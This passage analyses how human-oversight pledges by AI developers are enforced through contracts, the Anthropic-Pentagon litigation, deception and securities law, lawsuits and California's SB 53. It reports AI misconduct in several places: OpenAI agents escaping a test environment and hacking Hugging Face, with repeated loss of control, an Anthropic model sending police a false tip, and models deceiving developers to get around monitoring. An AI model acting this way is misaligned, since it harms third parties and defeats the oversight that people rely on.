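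On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept, and made two threats that no private customer could have made. If Anthropic refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a company from certain government work on security grounds, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

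Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, noted that the Department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

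Hegseth's announcement went well beyond the designation. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department later told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War. But by then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of working with it.

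### Two courts and two supply-chain laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the laws to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The company argued that the government had punished it for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and exceeded the powers Congress had granted. It did not accuse the Department of breaking the usage policy.

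In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The first law, section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not meet that definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. An official had written in the Department's memorandum that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The day after the formal designation, the same official emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

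The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held no bad motive is necessary, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic could not change a model it had already delivered, but the majority pointed out that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Department would need new versions.

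The two courts' readings of the statutes can be reconciled, since the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They disagree more deeply about motive, because Lin concluded that the government acted because Anthropic had publicly criticised it, whereas the D.C. Circuit found that the Department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

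The D.C. Circuit's finding is worse for human-oversight pledges in contracts than Lin's. If Lin is right, a supplier can insist on a limit and lose only the government's business. Under the majority's reading, that insistence can also justify the label. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that the company replacing Anthropic would have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

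The label under the 2018 law therefore remains in place. Lin's ruling set aside the other designation and blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) expects the full court to take it, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

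### What the contract protected and what Anthropic chose to defend

While the contract lasted, the Department could not lawfully use Claude for the two prohibited purposes, and it could not remove the prohibitions without Anthropic's agreement. That is why Hegseth needed an ultimatum. If Anthropic had only posted its usage policy as advice, he would have had nothing to negotiate about.

The contract could not force the Department to remain a customer. Lin noted that nobody disputed the Department's freedom to choose its supplier, and her ruling left it free to end its contracts lawfully. The contract also did not protect Anthropic from the ban or the label. The company had to rely instead on the Constitution and administrative law, which would have protected it equally without a contract.

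The contract also did not require Anthropic to refuse. A party can always release the other side from a restriction, and the government was demanding that release. The burden of repeal, d, was close to zero because the government, the only party whose consent Anthropic needed, had already given it. Keeping the pledge, however, carried a penalty. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the maximum value of the July 2025 agreement.

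Anthropic's managers chose to keep the two limits, for reasons of principle, reputation or both. The refusal may also have helped the company in some ways. Government lawyers pointed out that its valuation had risen since, although Lin attributed the limited damage to her earlier order suspending the measures. Like the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic chose, the episode is evidence about the current managers and does not show that a contract would hold less determined managers to the same promise.

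The weapons limit may also be less permanent than it looks. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that AI is "not yet reliable enough" for safe use in autonomous weapons, an objection that would weaken as models improve. Anthropic based its surveillance limit on a fundamental right, so more accurate models would not weaken that objection.

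### OpenAI's terms with the same customer

On 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had its own agreement with the Department. He said it included OpenAI's principles on domestic surveillance and on human responsibility for the use of force. The Intercept (2026) said readers should not expect proof. OpenAI did publish the main clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and on 2 March it added stronger wording on surveillance.

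| | Anthropic's policy for the Department | OpenAI's published clauses |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | A list of prohibited uses | "All lawful purposes" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law or Department policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data |
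| What the company can see | Neither prompts nor the monitoring scores | OpenAI runs its own filters on a cloud-only system, with cleared staff involved |

Anthropic's weapons clause was a standalone prohibition, whereas OpenAI's applies "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it adds little to the rules the Department must already follow. OpenAI's contract cites a January 2023 Department directive that requires commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each strike, and the Department, which wrote it, can change it.

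OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. The published wording supports this only in part. The requirement to test autonomous systems gives a date for the directive, but the sentence on human control refers to law and policy without a date. A court might accept OpenAI's reading, especially if unpublished clauses support it. The Department could argue just as easily that "requires" means whatever the rules require at the time it uses the system.

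OpenAI's surveillance clause is stronger than its weapons clause. American agencies can legally buy a lot of personal data from commercial brokers, but the March addition prohibits the Department from using OpenAI's system with such data to deliberately track Americans. A contract with "lawful use" wording can therefore still prohibit some uses that the law allows. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for incidental surveillance. For example, an analyst collecting data on a foreign target might learn a lot about the Americans who contact that person.

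OpenAI's third red line is against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The contract prohibits these only when existing rules require human approval. If Congress has not required human approval for some new kind of decision, the contract's "all lawful purposes" term appears to permit automating it.

### Who can detect a breach on a classified system

Anthropic had almost no way to check whether the Department kept to the company's limits. The government version of Claude recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not see the scores, so it had to rely on what the Department and its contractors told it. An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection, but the Department still cited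 the question as a reason to doubt that Anthropic's software would keep working. The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation.

OpenAI could check compliance better, if its system works as it describes. The company runs the safety filters itself, and its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the Department. OpenAI says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. But a filter that detects a request to compare two lists of names can't necessarily identify where the lists came from or what an officer will do with the answer. The cloud-only rule keeps OpenAI's models from running on a drone, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a drone to attack.

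Cleared employees who found a breach could tell OpenAI's management but could not publish classified evidence. Military inspectors and congressional committees can also investigate, but they mainly check whether the Department obeyed the law, not whether it followed a private supplier's terms. The public would probably learn of a breach only through a leak or an official disclosure.

OpenAI says it would respond to a breach by terminating the contract. That would stop further use but could not undo a strike or erase what an agency had learned. Ending a contract during a conflict would also invite the supply-chain risk label that Anthropic received. The D.C. Circuit's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. OpenAI has more power to cause such a shutdown than Anthropic did, because it controls its filters while the military uses the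 system. That control makes OpenAI's limits easier to enforce, but it would also make it easier to label the company a supply-chain risk.

### Who declares artificial general intelligence

Companies can bargain a safeguard away without threats, as Microsoft and OpenAI did. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received a licence to its technology. The licence excluded artificial general intelligence, and OpenAI's nonprofit board alone could decide when the company had reached it. The exclusion was meant to keep the most powerful systems under the nonprofit's control rather than a commercial partner's.

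The clause gave OpenAI valuable leverage, because its board could declare AGI and cut off a partner that had invested billions. It also gave both companies a reason to dispute the definition of AGI. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed in 2023 to tie AGI to systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits. That threshold would reassure an investor, but it does not measure whether people can control a system.

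Elon Musk, who was not a party to Microsoft's licence, tried to use its AGI exclusion in his first lawsuit against OpenAI, in February 2024. He asked the court to declare that GPT-4 was already AGI and that the licence therefore did not cover it. He withdrew the suit a few months later, and no court decided the question.

OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the terms on 28 October 2025, as part of OpenAI's restructuring. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI's board could no longer decide alone. This made the process more credible, since neither company could benefit from an implausible declaration. But the companies also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products to 2032 and included models developed after AGI, subject to safety guardrails, so less would depend on whether AGI had been declared.

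OpenAI and Microsoft changed the agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft had been due to stop once the panel verified AGI. They now run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's progress, up to a fixed total. A declaration of AGI could once have ended Microsoft's access to new models, but within about six months it had lost most of its commercial effect.

Both companies had good reasons. Microsoft wanted a secure supply of models, and OpenAI wanted freedom to work with other cloud companies and to raise money. Neither had to ask the people the original exclusion was meant to protect. The attorneys general who reviewed OpenAI's restructuring had no authority under the licence.

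### Whom a usage policy binds

Most of the promises in usage policies come from customers, even though the policies look like pledges by the developer. A customer that breaks the rules can lose access, but if the developer ignores the breach, it usually owes nothing to anyone else. Nothing in an ordinary policy stops the developer from using its own models for the purposes it forbids to others.

The developer can also grant exceptions. According to the Pentagon official Emil Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Department could call them in real time to seek an exception to a red line. Michael called this an attempt to control military operations, but Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought such control beyond its usage policies. Even if the offer was not an attempt at control, it shows that Anthropic could have waived the limits for one mission without telling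 the people they were meant to protect.

A public change to a usage policy may embarrass the developer, but others may never learn of a private amendment for one large customer. Other customers would still see the original policy on the website and could reasonably believe it applied to everyone.

### The sample pledge as a customer's clause

The sample pledge restricts the developer, so a customer would have to ask for it. Suppose a bank pays a developer $50 million a year and obtains this clause: "The supplier will not use any model internally until the committee named in this contract has approved it, and will send the customer each decision within five days." The bank then has standing to sue, and the reporting duty gives it some way to notice a breach.

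The bank would have good reason to complain if an unapproved model had handled its data or written software it uses. Its regulator might also ask how it supervises an important supplier. The bank might enforce the clause for less noble reasons, such as wanting a discount or a way out of an expensive contract. That would still help, because the bank can make a breach costly without caring about human control.

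In many other cases the bank would do nothing, because it liked the new model or would need a year to move to another supplier. If the danger were mainly to other people, such as the targets of a cyberattack by an escaped model, the bank would be suing at its own expense for their benefit. A rival developer that had agreed to the same restraint would have a stronger motive to object.

Damages might be negligible if the model did the bank no harm. With a fixed refund of 10% of the annual fee, or $5 million, the bank wouldn't have to prove a loss, but a court might reject a refund of the whole fee as a penalty. If the bank had a 20% chance of discovering the breach and always claimed its refund, the expected penalty, q·s, would be only $1 million, which a developer would pay for a month's lead over its rivals.

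The same clause in 200 similar contracts would carry a larger expected penalty. If one leak revealed the breach to every customer and all of them made claims, the expected penalty would be $200 million. If only a quarter did, it would be $50 million.

Paying 200 customers to drop the clause would be slow, but any one purchasing manager might quickly trade it away, and the developer could leave it out of every renewal. To guard against this, the contract could require the developer to publish any waiver, and could name an independent safety organisation as an intended beneficiary with its own right to seek an injunction. The contract would also have to state that the parties cannot remove that right without the organisation's consent. Otherwise, they could usually remove it at any time before the organisation had relied on it or gone to court.

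## Suing over broken or misleading promises

A developer that lies about its pledges can be liable to people it has no contract with. Companies must tell the truth about what they sell, and this includes any voluntary promises they advertise. Laws on deception mainly penalise a developer that keeps taking credit for a promise it isn't keeping. They don't require anyone to make a pledge or to keep it forever.

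### What makes a promise deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. To win a deception case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, must prove three elements:

1. The company made a representation, which can be a statement, an implication or a misleading omission.
2. The representation was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably.
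3. It was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers chose or did.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), published four days after the first White House commitments, argued that the FTC could enforce them on this basis. A company can make a representation in a blog post or at a public event, and senior company officials had affirmed the commitments at the White House. The FTC looks at the "net impression" on an ordinary consumer, so a hedge such as "prioritizing" does not automatically protect a company. The article's main precedents are cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor, a voluntary programme for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. Those cases were easier than an AI safety case would be, because a company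 either had a current certification or did not.

Materiality may be the hardest element to prove for the sample pledge. Few people choose a chatbot because a committee approves the models its developer uses internally. A hospital or bank choosing a supplier might care more, and the FTC protects business customers too. The FTC also presumes that express claims are material, since companies rarely advertise things they think don't matter to customers.

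States have similar laws. California's Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation without showing that anyone lost money. The total can be large because a court may count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

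These laws can cover statements about a company's conduct as well as its products. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court let an activist sue Nike over press releases and letters defending conditions in the factories that made its shoes. A developer's account of how it supervises its models also describes the company's own conduct. The activist did not have to show any loss of his own, but in 2004 California voters changed the law to require that private plaintiffs have lost money or property because of the practice.

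Investors who sue for securities fraud under federal Rule 10b-5 have more to prove. They must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement that a reasonable investor would consider important, and that they relied on it when they traded and lost money as a result.

None of these laws covers puffery, the legal term for praise or optimism so vague that no reasonable person would rely on it. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued because the company had promoted its code of ethics while its chief executive was violating it. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2017 because it read the code as a set of aspirations, not a claim that everyone obeyed it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, however, a federal court in Texas let shareholders pursue claims against BP over statements that could be checked against documents, namely which operations its safety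 management system covered.

### Three wordings of the sample pledge

A developer could word the sample pledge as an aspiration, a description of its current practice, or a promise with a date.

| Wording | Consumer deception claim | Securities fraud claim |
|---|---|---|
| "We strive to keep people in charge of the models we use." | Weak, because there is little to disprove | Weak, because it is probably puffery |
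| "A named human committee approves every model before we put it to work." | Strong after one unapproved model, if customers care | Possible if managers knew or were reckless and investors lost money |
| "From 1 March 2027, a named human committee will approve every model before we put it to work." | Before March, depends on what the company intended; afterwards, much like the second wording | Similar, but warnings about the future may protect the company |

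The aspiration could still mislead in context. If the company printed it above a list of committee members and approved models, an ordinary reader might conclude that the committee approves everything.

The description of present practice becomes false on the day an unapproved model goes into use. A bank that renewed its subscription the following week, after reading that description, would have a good argument that the developer misled it. An honest mistake by the developer would not defeat an FTC claim, but it would probably defeat the investors' claim.

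For the dated promise, a plaintiff needs evidence of what managers intended when they made it. A January email showing they had already decided not to set up the committee would be enough. If they planned to set it up and changed their minds in February, the promise was not false when they made it. But if the page is still online in April and there is no committee, readers will assume that one is at work. The White House accord also sets deadlines, and a signatory that advertised its compliance in February 2027 without having hired an auditor would similarly be making a false statement of fact, even though the accord has no penalty.

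### Why an announced change usually escapes

If the developer announces on Monday that it is abolishing the committee and deploys an unapproved model on Tuesday, there is no false statement to sue over, because the pledge was accurate until it was withdrawn and the announcement was accurate too. Google publicly removed its weapons exclusion, and Anthropic publicly withdrew its promise to pause, so critics of either decision would have had little basis for a deception claim.

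OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power is a more plausible target for a lawsuit, because the company did not withdraw it. A plaintiff would still have had to prove that OpenAI did not intend to keep the promise when it made it in July 2023, or that it later misled customers about keeping it. The plaintiff would also have had to show that the promise mattered to people who bought OpenAI's products.

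A developer that stopped consulting its committee in January but did not announce the change until June could still be liable for the months in between. It might also owe something to customers who had already relied on the old promise. In 2004 the FTC accused Gateway Learning, which sold children's reading programmes, of promising not to share customers' personal data, then rewriting its privacy policy and applying the new terms to data it already held. The FTC treated that as an unfair practice. A customer that had paid an AI developer for a year in advance because of the committee could make a similar argument, though a refund would probably settle the matter.

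In the formula, deception law raises the expected sanction for a breach (q·s) but adds almost nothing to the burden of repeal (d).

The rules also give a company's lawyers a reason to prefer "we aim to" over "we do", but there is little evidence of how often they act on it. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) says it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, without specifying in that phrase which ones it already meets. Such wording helps a defendant, but it may simply be accurate. Google made its AI principles vaguer in 2025, but cited competition as the reason.

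Climate pledges offer a rough comparison. In a 2022 survey by the consultancy South Pole, about a quarter of companies with science-based emissions targets did not plan to publicise them. Fear of accusations may have contributed, but the survey could not isolate the effect of lawsuits. Customers also give companies a reason to be specific, since "we care about oversight" does not help them choose between two suppliers. Deception law probably makes pledges vaguer mainly when nobody is demanding details.

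### The lawsuits against AI developers

Several pending cases concern the safety of AI systems, but only some of them depend on what a company promised.

| Plaintiff and defendant | Legal basis | Remedy sought | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California v. OpenAI | Unfair Competition Law; public nuisance | Changes to its practices, civil penalties, surrender of profits | Filed 16 November 2026 |
| Group of state attorneys general v. OpenAI | State consumer protection laws | Court orders and penalties available under those laws | Filed 14 October 2026 |
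| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology v. OpenAI | Unfair Competition Law, based on California's computer crime law | Injunctions and legal fees, no damages | Filed 29 September 2026; OpenAI denies liability |
| Public Citizen and three other nonprofits v. five developers | Unfair Competition Law | A halt to new frontier models | Filed 12 November 2026 |

California's case against OpenAI comes closest to a lawsuit over a broken human-oversight pledge. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI had assured the public it ran such tests "under strict control and with constant oversight". He says OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the hack that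 its agents had got out, and had not followed its internal policies. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

"Strict control" and "constant oversight" are Bonta's summary of OpenAI's assurances, so much will depend on what OpenAI actually said. A court might dismiss "strict control" as puffery, but "constant oversight" is easier to test because logs can show whether anyone was watching. The public nuisance claim concerns the danger, so OpenAI could not avoid it by withdrawing its assurances. Bonta's office negotiated the 2025 memorandum on OpenAI's governance, but the complaint's caption cites only the two general laws.

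In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI said in response that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major lab has identified. This does not address the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions, though it may be a fair objection to the choice of defendant.

The other states' lawsuits concern harm to ChatGPT's users. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that a group of attorneys general accused OpenAI of misleading users, including children, about the chatbot's safety. Boone counts at least eight states with such suits, which allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving the model. A win for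 the states would help establish that safety assurances are material to consumers, though these cases don't test whether people can control OpenAI's systems.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June and asked on 28 September for a temporary injunction to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). If he succeeds, a court will impose a form of oversight on OpenAI whether or not the company promised it.

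### Who can sue over the Hugging Face attack

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) brought its own case over the attack, based on an injury to itself. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* identifies the plaintiff as a public-interest nonprofit, although Duball described the case as a class action.

LASST relies on three California statutes. It accuses OpenAI of violating section 502 of the Penal Code, which prohibits knowingly accessing computers without permission. It uses the Unfair Competition Law to sue over that violation in civil court. It also cites section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in effect since January 2026, which bars a developer from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm".

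That rule removes one defence but doesn't prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. LASST's best evidence may be the dates it takes from OpenAI's and METR's reports. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the complaint, agents took control of an internal software tool on 26 June and OpenAI took it offline on 5 July. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face that began on 10 July. LASST can argue that OpenAI had been warned by then. OpenAI can answer that knowing about one failure doesn't mean it knowingly broke into another company.

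LASST must also show that it lost something. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar loss in 2023, in a case between a doctors' association and the insurer Aetna, as long as the organisation was responding to the practice and not merely preparing to sue. Hugging Face has a far more obvious injury, but LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said his group went ahead because Hugging Face was not taking action.

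OpenAI would face the same claim in this case even if it had never promised to contain its agents or made any other safety pledge, so it could not have avoided the claim by changing the pledges on its website.

### The attempt to halt frontier development

The nonprofits suing the five developers rely even less on promises. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they argue that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division have no realistic plan to prevent the harm their systems cause. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), two of the practices they call unlawful are recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its successors, and the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. A day after the filing, no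 defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

The plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Such an order would restrain the companies more than any pledge they have made. But the plaintiffs must connect the danger to a breach of the law, and a court may hesitate to halt an industry because of predictions.

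Many of those predictions come from the defendants. For example, the complaint cites Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". If a company speaks candidly about danger, its words can therefore be used as evidence against it, which gives it another reason to choose them carefully.

AI developers that slow down together could also face antitrust suits. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes one that accuses the four companies of harming paying subscribers by coordinating to slow AI development.

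### What the FTC has done

Public reports up to early December 2026 describe an FTC investigation but no enforcement case over an AI developer's safety pledge. The agency confirmed the investigation on 30 September. It began in the summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which cites CBS.

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. Curi reports that the agency asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing. Those documents would let its lawyers compare what the companies told customers with what happened. The agency also plans to make top executives testify.

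A first deception case usually leads to an order rather than a fine, but the order can matter more. FTC orders commonly last 20 years, and a company cannot cancel one on its own. An order requiring OpenAI to describe its oversight accurately would make d much higher than it is for a web page. Breaking an order can also be expensive. In 2012, Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had violated an earlier order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking.

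Whether the FTC uses these powers depends partly on politics. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, and Swenson reports that Trump has so far encouraged the companies to police themselves. State attorneys general can sue without the FTC's permission, so the threat of a lawsuit depends less on one administration.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave it new duties to investors. A listed company must publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public, file annual and quarterly reports, and promptly report certain major events. It does not have to announce every broken promise. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements. But if Anthropic had told investors that a committee approved every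 model, leaving out an exception could make that statement misleading.

Claims in a prospectus carry an extra risk for the company because section 11 of the Securities Act lets people who bought shares issued under a false prospectus sue without proving that the company intended to deceive them. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic says it intends its Long-Term Benefit Trust to be independent and its trustees to know about AI safety, among other fields. An investor could check the trustees' finances and careers, but a statement of intention is harder to prove false than a statement of fact.

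Companies also protect themselves with risk factors, the section of a prospectus that warns investors what could go wrong. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic's runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor who read that would struggle to claim later that Anthropic hid the danger. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow frontier development alone, which would undermine a claim that it had promised investors it would.

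A warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent, Alphabet, for warning of possible data problems without disclosing a known flaw in its Google+ social network. Duball, citing a Reuters report from September, quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that misalignment "may result in real-world consequences". By the time of the public filing on 26 October, news organisations had reported that an Anthropic model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. That publicity would make it hard to argue that Anthropic had concealed such incidents, but investors could still sue over any it had kept secret.

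Federal law also protects many forecasts and plans from private fraud suits if a company attaches meaningful warnings. This safe harbour does not cover an initial public offering, but it can cover the reports and announcements that follow. A dated version of the sample pledge would therefore carry less risk of a private fraud suit for Anthropic in its next annual report than in its prospectus.

The warnings can help other plaintiffs. The State of AI, an industry website, wrote that a frank account of the danger from Anthropic would give every plaintiff's lawyer a useful document, while a mild one would contradict the company's own alignment researchers. Two days after Anthropic filed its amended prospectus, the nonprofits seeking to halt frontier development cited its warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

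A listing also means that many more people can sue. Investors can bring a fraud claim without the minimum stake that Delaware requires for benefit-corporation suits. They also need not prove that they read the pledge, because courts generally presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects a company's public statements. Suppose Anthropic were worth the $1.5 trillion expected before its listing, and its shares fell 5%, or $75 billion in total, when investors learned that it had lied about its committee. If the investors who bought during the deception and still held their shares owned a tenth of the company, they would lose about $7.5 billion, far more than any refund in the earlier customer contracts.

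Most such cases settle for a small fraction of the losses, and the company pays, so much of the cost falls on its current shareholders rather than on the managers who lied. The claim also depends on a fall in the share price. If investors welcomed the news because the unapproved model had put Anthropic ahead of its rivals, they would have no loss to recover, even if the model was very dangerous.

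## How California and New York turn a company's own framework into a legal duty

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has made it illegal for a large AI developer to depart from its own safety framework, even if doing so misleads no customer or investor. New York will have a similar law from January 2027. Both states require a company to follow its framework, but they let the company decide most of its contents and change it later.

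### One test for models and another for companies

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other major changes by the developer.

Under the Act, a frontier developer is a company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report serious incidents, publish basic information about each new frontier model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers need a safety framework, and only they can incur the Act's civil penalty.

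A company can therefore fall under the Act while most of its models do not. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. If Kaplan counted operations as the Act does, the Act doesn't require Anthropic to publish a transparency report for those models or apply its statutory framework to them. The Act encourages developers to report incidents involving such models but doesn't require it.

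Anthropic is still a large frontier developer if it has ever trained a model above the compute threshold, because the definition has no expiry date and the company's revenue is far above $500 million. It evidently accepts that the law applies to it, since it publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply.

The counting rule is unclear in one case. A developer can improve a small model by training it on a larger model's answers, and the Act doesn't specify whether the operations that produced those answers count. A company that left them out would have more models below the threshold.

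By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the Act's definitions so that they still describe the frontier. Kaplan's statement is a strong reason to update them. But the department can only recommend changes, and until the legislature acts, developers that learn to train good models with less computing power will have fewer models covered by the Act.

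### What a large developer must write, publish and report

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for its frontier models. The framework must cover ten subjects. It must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risk once a model might cross one, and uses outside assessors. It must also cover internal governance, the use of recognised standards, the security of unreleased model weights, incident response and updates to the framework. The company must also describe how it reviews risks before deploying a model or using it extensively internally, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use.

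The Act lets the developer decide what these descriptions contain. An analysis prepared for the California State Assembly in September 2025 noted that the bill set no particular standards for them, and that developers only had to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company with a weak procedure can comply by describing it accurately and following it.

The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

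By the time it releases a new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. It doesn't have to publish this for a model that only it uses, but it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries sent to the office are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The Act lets officials share incident reports and employees' complaints with the legislature and the federal government, but it doesn't give similar permission for these summaries.

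SB 53 also prohibits a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its framework. Unlike an investor suing for fraud, the state does not have to show that anyone relied on the statement or lost money. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Act recognises four kinds of incident:

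1. Somebody steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

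Employees are most likely to know that a company has ignored its framework. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies to reports made to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

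An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. These rules also protect employees who warn about general-purpose models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so they could cover an Anthropic safety researcher who reports a danger from one of the smaller Claude models.

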